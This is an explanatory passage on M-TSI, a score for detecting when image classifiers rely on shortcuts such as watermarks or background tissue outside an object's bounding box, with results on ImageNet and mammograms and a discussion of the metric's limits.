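M-TSI = (largest influence outside the object's box) / (largest influence inside it).

If removing a watermark token lowers confidence by 0.30 and removing the most important token on the object lowers it by 0.10, the M-TSI is 3. A score above 1 suggests that the model relies on something outside the box. A second score compares average influences instead.

On ImageNet, high scores led the researchers to photos where the models relied on watermarks. Among correctly classified images, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for a model trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, a model of the same design pretrained without labels. On mammograms, some high scores came from fat tissue in the chest, outside the breast.

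A high score can also occur when the model doesn't rely on the shortcut. Space bars, ping-pong balls and hockey pucks had some of the highest scores, partly because the objects were tiny or the bounding boxes were inconsistent. In one photo of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few of the plants, so a model that used the other plants would appear to rely on the background.

Removing tokens one at a time can also miss a model's reliance on a watermark, since the model may still recognise a four-token watermark from the remaining three. Removing groups of tokens could reveal this reliance, but each image has 19,110 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more.
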